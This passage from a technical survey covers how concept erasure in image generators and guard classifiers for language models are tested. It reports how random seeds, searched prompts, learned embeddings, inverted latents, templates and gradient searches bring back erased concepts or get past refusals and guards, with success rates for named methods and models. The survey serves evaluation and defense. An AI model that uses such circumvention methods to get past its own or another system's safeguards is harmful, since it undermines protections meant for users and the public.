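The rates fell more slowly after 16 queries, but they were still falling, and for the largest model the last step removed another quarter of the harmful answers. The table therefore only weakly supports Dutt and colleagues' interpretation that there is a "harm floor", a level below which more filtering does not help.

The filter's design probably accounts for much of the harm that remained. It had to return one of the model's answers, whereas a real filter can refuse. It also measured risk by keywords, so it could choose a harmful answer over a safe one if the harmful answer had milder wording. The researchers also used keywords to label harm, without human review, which makes the exact percentages doubtful. Dutt and colleagues say that their figures are not definitive lower bounds for every safety mechanism and do not show alignment to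 be impossible.

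## Testing an image generator for concepts said to be erased

A developer who uses concept erasure usually claims that the model no longer generates images of some concept. An evaluator can test this claim first with ordinary prompts, then with many random seeds, inputs found by searching, and finally pictures that already show part of the concept.

The measurement is much the same at every stage. The tester generates a large set of images, runs a detector over them and counts any image in which the detector finds the concept as a failure. Most of the published results concern Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022, and a few recurring erasure methods. ESD retrains the model to steer away from the concept. UCE edits the layers that connect words to the image, so that the concept's name produces something else. MACE combines this kind of edit with light retraining. Receler adds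 small modules to the model and trains them partly on prompts optimized to bring the concept back.

### Ordinary prompts

The obvious test is to prompt the generator with the concept's name, and many erasure methods do well on it. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) also tested prompts that describe the concept without naming it. One prompt for "dog" mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts, including household objects, celebrities, art styles and company logos.

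On everyday objects, the original model drew the correct object in 94.3% of images when the prompt named it and in 76.8% when a long description replaced the name. After erasure with MACE, those rates fell to 1.4% and 29.5%, a reduction of over 98% for names but only about 62% for descriptions. After erasure with UCE, they were 17.4% and 26.2%. A tester who used only names would have ranked MACE far ahead of UCE, although UCE did slightly better on descriptions.

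A tester should run every prompt through the original model as well, because the other results can't be interpreted without that baseline. One method, FMN, left objects in 94.2% of images, but the figure for its starting model was 92.7%, so the method appears to have had no effect. With celebrities, omitting the baseline would make a method look more effective than it was. MACE kept the right face out of 97.6% of images generated from long descriptions, but the original model had already failed to produce the right face in 92.5% of them.

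The test should also include prompts that sound harmless. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts label 8,015 images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror, and scored the prompts with a classifier for toxic text. Prompts with low or moderate scores produced safe and unsafe images in almost equal numbers, while most of the highly toxic prompts produced safe ones. Many of the toxic prompts came from an internet forum and expressed opinions, so they contained little that the model could draw.

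### Many random seeds

The initial noise comes from a seed, a number that the software turns into a particular random array. Benchmarks often fix the seed to make their results repeatable, but such a test covers only one picture per prompt, and a user who dislikes the first picture will ask for another.

If each image has a probability *p* of showing the concept, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent images is

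1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If erasure fails in 1% of images, someone who wants a picture of the erased concept and generates 100 images in an evening has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The same formula limits what a test with no failures can show. A model that fails on 1% of images has about a 5% chance of producing 300 images without a failure. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 images can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a failure.

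This bound applies to the average over the prompts in the test. Suppose the tester uses 300 prompts with one seed each, and one of the prompts fails half the time. The test has an even chance of missing it, and anyone who later finds that prompt will get the picture in about half of their tries. To bound each prompt's failure rate at 1%, the tester would need 300 seeds per prompt, or 90,000 images. At five seconds per image, that takes 125 hours on one computer, which is feasible for a developer about to make an irreversible release.

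Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured how much the seed matters. They took 200 prompts from a benchmark for nudity and ran each one first with the benchmark's fixed seed and then with 20 random seeds, which gave 4,000 images per erasure method. By their summary, nearly 1,000 of the 4,000 images from erased models still contained nudity. They then took only the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed and measured how often these failed with other seeds. The results for the individual methods vary enormously:

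| Method | Failures with the fixed seed | Failures with 20 random seeds | Failures on prompts that had passed with the fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
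| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues stress that the concept re-emerged in up to 55% of images, but that figure comes from FMN, which had hardly erased anything. For the four methods they focused on (EAP, Receler, ESD and ACE), the concept re-emerged in 4% to 25% of images. Retraining the models with extra attention to the noise that still produced nudity reduced this range to between 0.5% and 10%. SalUn had the fewest failures, but its images matched their prompts worst.

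The first two columns of figures are nearly the same, so one fixed seed per prompt was enough to estimate the average failure rate, but not to identify which prompts were safe. With ESD, prompts that had passed failed in 7% of later images. If they all failed at that rate, about 77% of them would produce at least one failure in 20 tries. The true share is probably lower, because some prompts will fail often and others never, but a list of prompts that each passed on one seed is still unreliable. Even 20 seeds without a failure on a single prompt show only that its failure rate is probably below about 14%.

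The evaluator needs results for the exact model that the developer intends to release, because an erasure method that works well in one study can work poorly in another. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' runs, ESD cut the number of nude images by 85%. When Chen and colleagues used ESD to remove nudity, violence and horror together, its two variants cut the number of unsafe images by only 5% and 8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the small reductions to settings that have to be tuned to each concept.

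### Searched inputs

Testing with random seeds shows what a user would get without much effort. Anyone with the weights can also optimize the inputs, so the next test is to search deliberately for inputs that make the erasure fail.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, ran such searches with harmless concepts: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They erased each one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, and compared ordinary prompts with inputs of three other kinds:

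- Searched prompts are made of words, like ordinary ones, but an algorithm has chosen the words to bring the concept back.
- A learned embedding replaces a word with a list of numbers that software has fitted to example pictures. People use these embeddings to add their own pet or product to generated images.
- An inverted latent is a starting noise worked out backwards from an existing picture, so that denoising leads back towards it. Some editing software begins this way.

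The last two can be prepared with white-box access to the erased model, or on the original model if the searcher has only that. The original model drew the requested thing in 96.1% of images from ordinary prompts. The erased models did so at these rates:

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Searched prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embeddings, prepared on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
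| Learned embeddings, white-box access | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latents, prepared on the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latents, white-box access | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The rows for inverted latents give the hardest of several conditions. In the easiest condition with white-box access, the rates still exceeded 50%.

Receler resisted searched prompts because its developers had trained it on similar ones. That training helped somewhat against learned embeddings and hardly at all against inverted latents. A developer who reports that a model resists searched prompts has therefore not shown that it resists other kinds of attack, and the result could partly reflect training on similar prompts.

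The white-box rows are the relevant ones here because everyone has white-box access to an open-weight model. Weng and colleagues remark that such access is rarely realistic, which may be true for a model behind a website.

The results from inverted latents are harder to interpret because the starting noise already carries much of the original picture. A high rate may partly measure how well the model copies its input. A model never trained on the concept would be a useful control. If it also returned a recognisable airplane, the test would be weak evidence about erasure. The result still matters for editing, where the user supplies a photograph and wants it back with a change. Learned embeddings are better evidence that the model can still generate the concept, because each image starts from fresh random noise.

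Testing concept erasure requires both random seeds and prompt searches. In a study by Komaei Koma and colleagues, two erasure methods, ESD and ACE, failed at almost the same rate over 20 seeds, in 12.8% and 12.3% of images. When the team searched for prompts with white-box access, the success rate was 76.4% against ESD and 2.8% against ACE, a difference that testing with seeds alone would have missed.

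The ACE figures also show the risk of relying on the search alone. Prompts found by a search without access to the model succeeded against ACE only 0.2% of the time, far less often than the benchmark's ordinary prompts. The two sets of prompts differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but ordinary prompts can still succeed when a search fails, and the search may have failed only because it was a poor one.

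A searcher can also optimize the noise itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight erasure methods this way in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* and found that erased concepts came back more often than under earlier kinds of search. A release test that searches only over prompts therefore leaves out the noise, which every home user controls.

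### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

A model that hardly ever draws an airplane on request can do so nine times in ten with a different input. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, explain this by proposing that methods called "erasure" do two different things. Some teach the model to avoid the concept, so the prompt no longer leads to it but another input still can. Others destroy the concept, making the model unlikely to draw it by any route.

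If this is right, the two kinds of model should also differ in what they draw instead. When a model has lost the concept, the prompt still guides it toward where the concept was, and it draws something closely related, so its replacements should look alike. A model that avoids the concept is no longer guided that way, so its replacements should vary. Lu and colleagues tracked the replacements as they increased the erasure strength. Two of the more destructive methods tended to settle on one replacement, while ESD produced a wider variety. They admit that this sign is unreliable, since avoidance can produce consistent replacements too.

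The main tests covered ten objects, such as a parachute and a golf ball, and three art styles, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures below are the shares of images that a classifier assigned to the erased concept. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then trains the model against them. RECE repeatedly edits out whatever input still produces it. Task Vector trains the model towards the concept, then shifts the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. The ESD results are for the variant that changes more of the network.

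| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched prompt | Learned embedding | Extra noise during sampling | Finishing a picture begun by the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% |
| ESD | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% |
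| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all six methods look successful, and UCE and STEREO differ by only 4.4 points. With learned embeddings, UCE's rate rises to 71.2% and STEREO's to 6.3%. UCE closely fits the description of avoidance because it redirects the concept's name. Gradient ascent is the clearest case of destruction, but both it and STEREO damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated things more than UCE did.

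Destroying a concept makes pictures of it improbable whatever the input, while avoidance makes them improbable only for the usual prompts. A searcher can therefore bring back an avoided concept by changing the input.

RECE, however, does not fit cleanly into either class. Its rate was 7.2% under searched prompts, which looks like destruction, but 58.2% under learned embeddings, which looks like avoidance. A developer who had run only the prompt search would have put RECE in the same class as gradient ascent. The labels are best understood as descriptions of how a model behaves across many tests, so the evaluator still has to run those tests.

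### Visual context

The last kind of test gives the model a picture that already contains a hint of the concept. Lu and colleagues did this in two ways.

In the first test, models that had undergone concept erasure had to fill in the hidden part of a picture. Learned embeddings had failed to recover the erased concept from the model treated with Task Vector, but when given part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, that model filled in the rest recognisably. The models treated with STEREO and gradient ascent produced little that made sense.

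The classifier assigned between 62% and 69% of the completed pictures to the erased concept for every erasure method, compared with 78% for the original model. These percentages can make the methods look worse than they were, because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part that had not been hidden. A picture of a church could therefore still be classified as a church even if the filled-in middle was a grey smear. Lu and colleagues also used a similarity score to compare only the filled-in area with the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7, which agrees better with what the pictures looked like.

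In the second test, the original model began a picture and the erased model finished it. The last column of the table gives the results when the switch came a fifth of the way through. With an earlier switch, STEREO's rate was only 3.2%, while UCE's was already 42.7%. A little more context from the original model was therefore enough to undo much of STEREO's advantage.

This second test is more useful for diagnosis than for simulating misuse, because anyone who has the original model can already draw the concept with it. A developer who releases only the erased model still has both models and can use the test to find out how much of the concept remains.

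Lu and colleagues also tried adding more randomness than usual during generation and keeping the best of several results. This method needs neither a hint nor an optimized prompt. It was less effective than learned embeddings on average, but it sometimes succeeded where the searches had failed. In one case, it recovered a church that neither a learned embedding nor a searched prompt could.

No single test found every failure, so the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Li and colleagues define resistance by the highest rate that any test achieves. That is the right choice for a release decision, because someone misusing the model will use whichever input works. Averaging the tests in the table would make STEREO look excellent and hide the 21.2% result. But the highest rate depends on which tests the developer ran, so a report should list them and the effort spent on each.

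### Old models, harmless stand-ins and automatic detectors

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was four years old when several of these studies appeared. Li and colleagues list 22 earlier erasure methods and the models for which their developers had published tests or code. Nineteen cover the first generation of Stable Diffusion, five the later SDXL, five FLUX and one Stable Diffusion 3. The list is incomplete, but it shows that developers have concentrated on the first generation.

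Part of the reason is technical. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains that most methods target cross-attention, the component through which the words of the prompt influence the image. FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention component, and they process the prompt with an additional text model, so the older methods do not carry over directly.

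Computing needs and habit also influence which models researchers test. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a public benchmark for 12 techniques, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and leaves newer versions to future work. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) relies mainly on version 1.4 to save computation, but includes a preliminary study on FLUX. *TEA* (2026) covers both version 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, a recent transformer model.

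The best figures for newer models come from Komaei Koma and colleagues, who repeated their test with 20 seeds. On FLUX.1 [dev], a method designed for FLUX reduced the share of images containing nudity from 38.9% to 25.1%. That removed only about a third of the failures, whereas ESD had removed 85% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3, a different method left failures in 31.1% of images. Each result covers one method on one model, so they don't prove newer generators are harder to edit, but they give no reason to assume the older results are too pessimistic. Both models date from 2024, and these runs covered random seeds only.

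Harmless stand-ins let a tester measure an erasure method without making harmful pictures, but they may be easier to erase than the concept that matters. Komaei Koma and colleagues also erased ten ordinary objects, with 500 seeds for each. EAP left the object recognisable in 0.0% of images and ESD in 1.2%. For nudity, EAP failed in 28.6% and ESD in 12.8%. Different prompts and detectors account for some of the gap, but a developer who had tested EAP only on these objects would have greatly overestimated how well it erases nudity.

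Results also vary between stand-ins. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Receler averaged 15.0% with ordinary prompts, but the figure was 2.0% for dogs and 50.7% for cars. They suspect that cars are difficult because they look so varied. If so, a tester should choose several stand-ins that are as broad and varied as the real concept, and pay more attention to the worst result than to the average.

Every rate in these studies also depends on the detector. After ESD had erased everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they still appeared in 1.2% of images according to Komaei Koma and colleagues, 10.3% according to Wei and colleagues and 26.5% according to Weng and colleagues. The studies used different objects, prompts and rules for counting a failure. Komaei Koma and colleagues counted an image only if the object was the classifier's top prediction, whereas Weng and colleagues used a detector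 that can find the object anywhere in the picture. It is much safer to compare methods within one study than to compare results between studies.

Komaei Koma and colleagues checked their nudity results with a second detector and with five human annotators, who labelled 2,000 images per method from a sample of 100 prompts. The failure rates came out like this:

| Method | Second detector | Main detector | Human annotators |
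|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

Human raters and the two automatic detectors rank the methods in almost the same order, so a detector is good enough for choosing between methods, but the failure rates it reports can be too low. In images from ESD and ACE, people found nudity about twice as often as the main detector did and more than four times as often as the second. If a detector misses half the failures, detecting none in 300 images puts an upper bound of about 2% on the true failure rate, rather than the 1% the tester would have reported.

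People also disagree about such images. Chen and colleagues had three experts label each image and counted an image as unsafe if a majority found any of the three themes in it. They compared several detectors with these labels and attributed part of the disagreement to different levels of tolerance and part to abstract or artistic pictures. A developer therefore has to write down what counts as a failure before the test begins.

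Searches can also cause the opposite error. As Li and colleagues point out, a high success rate may mean only that the search fooled the detector, which would be another case of verifier hacking. The detector that judges the results should therefore differ from any model that guided the search. People should also look at a sample of the images, including some that the detector passed.

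## Testing a text model and its guard classifier

A language model trained to refuse harmful requests and the guard model published with it are separate targets. On a service that runs both, an attacker needs a prompt that the guard lets through and the model answers. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the guard, and then only has to get past the model's refusals. A tester therefore needs separate results for the model, the guard, and the two together.

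The combined result can't be calculated from the separate results for the model and the guard. If the model answers 20% of harmful prompts, the guard misses 10%, and the failures are independent, 2% of prompts would get past both. But someone attacking the system searches for a prompt on which both fail, and the 2% rate doesn't measure how hard such a prompt is to find.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often a malicious prompt leads to an unsafe answer. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had an automatic judge label 41,944 answers. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and the prompt's label matched the answer's label only 50.46% of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from the prompts, because only 520 of the roughly 3,200 malicious ones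 asked outright for something harmful. The others were prompt injections, which try to override a developer's instructions and need not ask for anything dangerous.

The models also failed on different prompts. Of the prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. A developer who has tested a guard with one model should test it again before pairing it with another.

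A prompt changes only by whole tokens, so the searcher can use a gradient to choose replacements that might help, but has to run the model on them to find out whether they do. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token phrases. Every search covers a tiny fraction of these, so a failed search is weak evidence that no phrase works.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Developers mostly report their guards' scores on public benchmarks. For example, the two guards in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) average 90.9 and 92.1 out of 100 across seven such benchmarks. The score combines the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But developers can also train their guards on the public prompts, or on very similar ones.

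Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The paper breaks the results down for nine of the guards. The first two columns of figures give the share of prompts that each guard classified correctly:

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts allowed, both sets |
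|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety, 8 billion | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
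| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Every guard scored lower on the new prompts, but the new set also had a much smaller share of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that allowed everything would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Based on those totals, the larger Llama Guard 3 caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point drop in score has little to do with the prompts being new. Qwen3Guard, however, was much worse at catching the harmful new prompts. It caught at most 36% of them, compared with about 90% of the harmful public ones.

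Young suggests that the guards with the smallest drops, Granite Guardian 3.2 and the small Llama Guard 3, may be better choices where new attacks are likely. But both also blocked about a third of the harmless prompts, and a guard that blocks so many will stop some unfamiliar attacks even if it can't tell them from harmless prompts.

The new prompts mostly put a request into a plausible professional setting. Young wrote them for the study and did not optimize them, so the results show how a guard handles unfamiliar wording, not how it handles a determined search for wording that gets past it. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 percentage points. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, one sample prompt asks what protects an organisation against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably allow. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on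 the public prompts, but concedes that a difference in style could also explain the fall. Either explanation is a reason for a host choosing a guard to test it on unpublished prompts.

Two guards sometimes replied to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Nemotron Safety did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%, and some of these replies contained the material the guard should have blocked. An automatic check produced these counts, and Young verified only a sample by hand. A host should treat anything other than a clear verdict as a block and never pass the guard's own text to the user.

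The instructions wrapped around the prompt also affect a guard's score. ShieldGemma's 2-billion-parameter version scored between 48.6% and 69.3% depending on which of seven templates Young used, so a developer should test with the template it intends to ship. Qwen3Guard varied by only one point. Young proposes such stability as a sign that a guard will generalize, but this is hard to accept because the most stable guard had the largest fall.

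### Searches aimed at the guard

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive evaluation of four guard models and of the paper's own defense, LADE. LADE looks at the probabilities that the language model gives to the first token of its answer, and blocks the prompt if they resemble those that harmful prompts produce. It has no separate guard. The protected model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the searcher had white-box access to everything.

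The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each defense caught, first when the search was aimed only at the language model and then when it was aimed at the defense as well:

| Defense | Search ignores the defense | Search targets the defense | Caught out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.613 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.917 | 0.000 | 0 |
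| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 1.000 | 0.020 | 1 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 0.997 | 0.220 | 11 |
| LADE | 1.000 | 0.480 | 24 |

Lee and colleagues describe both columns as results on 50 prompts, but 0.917 of 50 is not a whole number. The earlier scores match those in a separate comparison in the same paper, which seems to use about 300 prompts. The discrepancy makes little difference for the guards whose scores fell to zero.

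Fifty prompts are enough to show that a defense is weak. If a guard catches none of 50, its true catch rate against that search is probably below 6%. Fifty prompts are much less useful for measuring a defense that partly works. LADE caught 24, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 62%. That is still probably higher than WildGuard's rate, which is between about 12% and 36%.

Those ranges reflect only chance variation in which prompts were sampled. They don't account for a better search, and Lee and colleagues' follow-up shows how much that can matter. They gave LADE examples of prompts that had evaded it and repeated the search against the improved version, whose catch rate fell from 96% to 48%. The original LADE caught only 24% in this stronger test, about the same as WildGuard in the first one. Lee and colleagues say that LADE is not fully robust, and that testing against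 one kind of attack can't establish robustness to others.

The table also records only whether the defense caught each prompt, not whether Llama 3 gave a harmful answer. A zero for Llama Guard 4 means that all 50 prompts got past the guard, but some of them may not have produced harmful answers.

Lee and colleagues think separate guards did worse because evading the guard and getting an answer are largely independent tasks. To evade LADE, the searcher has to disturb the same probabilities that lead to the answer. This explanation is plausible, but one experiment can't confirm it. The theorem about filters with less computing power than the model does not explain Llama Guard 4's failure, because that guard is larger than the model it was protecting.

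Other evidence also suggests that weak tests overstate how robust a defense is. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had put the failure rates near zero. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a defense that stayed robust against a search aimed at it, but that search was random, while Lee and colleagues' search used gradients. The two results can't be compared until somebody runs the same search against both defenses.

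### Counting the computation

Most tests report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries, which treats all tries as equally costly. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations. Running a model once takes roughly

2 × *N* × *L*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* the number of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 300 tokens therefore needs about 4.8 trillion. Adding up every run, including those of any helper model and the automatic judge, gives a curve of success against computation. From it, one can read off the computation at which half of the harmful requests have succeeded.

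They tested models without guards on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten tries each. One method searched with gradients and another used ready-made templates. Computation is in trillions of operations per request:

| Model | Gradient search: computation for 50% | Gradient search: success in ten tries | Templates: computation for 50% | Templates: success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
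| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

The largest Qwen2.5 model was 20 times as hard to break as the smallest with gradient search, but less than three times as hard with templates. A developer who tested only with gradient search would miss this smaller gap, and an attacker would presumably try templates first because they take less effort. Extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly more resistant to templates but considerably less resistant to gradient search. It helped most against a third method, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, reducing that method's success rate from 98% to 75%.

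The absolute figures are doubtful because, by the paper's own formula, a single check by its judge should take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than the totals for templates. The methods rank in the same order whether or not the judge is counted. Running times give a better idea of the effort, which is too small to deter someone with a decent computer and a free evening. A gradient search over all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one data-centre graphics card, or one to three minutes per request, and the other methods took 9 to 18 seconds.

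The same accounting applies to Lee and colleagues' test, which gave each defense the same number of search steps. Each step against Llama Guard 4 runs its 12 billion parameters as well as Llama 3's 8 billion, whereas LADE adds no model. The search against Llama Guard 4 therefore probably used about two and a half times as much computation as the one against LADE. This may have made LADE look slightly better by comparison, but Prompt Guard 2 adds almost no computation and still fell to zero.

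None of these studies combines the two approaches. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed for a particular defense, and Lee and colleagues did not report how the catch rate changed during the search. A developer with a written threat model could do both by running an adaptive search up to the misuser's budget and publishing the catch rate throughout the search.

### Unreliable judges

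A test with thousands of answers needs an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful. The judge is usually a language model, sometimes a guard model, so it can share a guard's weaknesses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labelers. The researchers attacked four open-weight models by several methods, kept the answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The labelers found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the rest of its data fits this reading.) Four other judges then classified a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, and did little better than chance.

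Mishra and colleagues' judge did much better, agreeing with one human annotator on 95% of 1,050 answers and with another on 93%. The results probably differ because the two papers tested different kinds of answers. Most of the answers in Mishra's study were plainly safe, and a judge that called everything harmless would have agreed with the first annotator about 85% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out everything that the first judge had considered safe, including the obvious refusals, so its judges faced only the harder cases. "Near chance" fairly describes how they did on those cases, but it would be misleading to apply it to judges in general.

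However, an attack's success rate depends on the hard cases. If the judge flags answers to 60% of requests as harmful, but only half of those answers are, the expected success rate is closer to 30%. The problem grows when a method generates many answers and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful, because this also selects for the judge's errors, as verifier hacking does with images. In one comparison, a method of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for these errors and the lowest afterwards.

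Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues report that three other judges agreed with theirs on 85% to 91% of answers, and that changing judges did not alter their conclusions. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The tester should collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. People have to label some of the answers, and they should include some unflagged ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had no human labels for unflagged answers, so it could not measure how much harm judges miss.

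### Whether the answer is any use

*A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately counted instructions as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if they would fail in practice. That makes sense for testing whether a model refuses, but it overstates what a misuser gains.

Checking the accuracy of dangerous instructions takes experts, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless stand-ins. They made models refuse maths problems or multiple-choice biology questions, got round the refusal by eight methods, and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

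(*B* − *A*) / *B*

where *B* is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse and *A* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the refusal has been evaded.

The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, which would take a model from 94 correct answers in 100 to about 8. Methods that rewrote the request tended to cause the largest losses, and how often a method got an answer had no clear relation to how often the answer was right. Larger models did not lose less accuracy. When the team used the existing safeguards of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, and maths problems reworded to sound dangerous, some methods got answers more than 99% of the time, with a loss of up to 26%.

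This loss of accuracy offers little reassurance about an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune it, and fine-tuning was one of the methods that preserved most of the accuracy. Unless the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data, a misuser who gets poor answers from searched prompts has a better option in fine-tuning. The loss matters more on a hosted service, where fine-tuning may not be possible. Even there, accuracy on grade-school maths is only a rough guide to how well a model would explain something dangerous.

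### Comparing text with images

In both the image and text tests, good results on familiar inputs were a poor guide to results on unfamiliar ones. UCE removed objects from most pictures when the prompt named them but failed against learned embeddings. Qwen3Guard likewise did well on public prompts and badly on new ones. Resistance to one kind of search also did not carry over to another. Receler resisted searched prompts but not inverted latents, and extra safety training helped Qwen3 against rewriting but not against gradient-based search.

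Researchers have found scoring errors in opposite directions for images and text. The nudity detectors missed failures that people saw, so the measured failure rates for erased image models were too low. In text, people rejected most of the answers that a judge had flagged, so the measured success rates were too high. The difference may partly reflect which samples people labelled, but a tester should not assume that a correction from one field applies in the other.

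*VisualErase* (2026) describes how testers of erased image models moved from searching over words to optimizing numerical inputs, and then to methods that need no text. The guard tests by Young and by Lee and colleagues used only prompts made of tokens. That is enough for a hosted service, which accepts only tokens, but someone running a model at home can also change the numbers that represent a prompt inside it. A developer who wants to know whether the model would still refuse after such changes would have to test them separately.

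Image generators and classifiers still need to be tested together. The erasure studies measured what a generator could still draw with no filter in place, so they don't show how often a search could both bring back an erased concept and get the picture past a classifier. Guards that read images can also raise false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) found that small changes to harmless pictures could make these guards flag them as unsafe. A host would not notice this if it tested only for harmful content that the guard misses.

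## Filtering the training data

A search over prompts, noise or latents can find only outputs that the model can produce, because in the steering formula given earlier, an output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. Concept erasure and refusal training try to make an unwanted output less likely after the model has learned to produce it, while filtering the training data tries to prevent that learning. Tse and colleagues consider filtering unusually durable because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never had.

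In practice, filtering never reduces the probability of an output to exactly zero. A language model that has read nothing about bridges could still output a particular bridge's correct load limit by luck. But someone who didn't already know the limit would struggle to pick it out from thousands of wrong answers. Pictures are easier to search for, because people and many classifiers can recognise the right picture even if the model rarely generates it.

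### A language model without one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the training data of several language models, then tried to restore it. They measured the models' knowledge of it with benchmark questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy.

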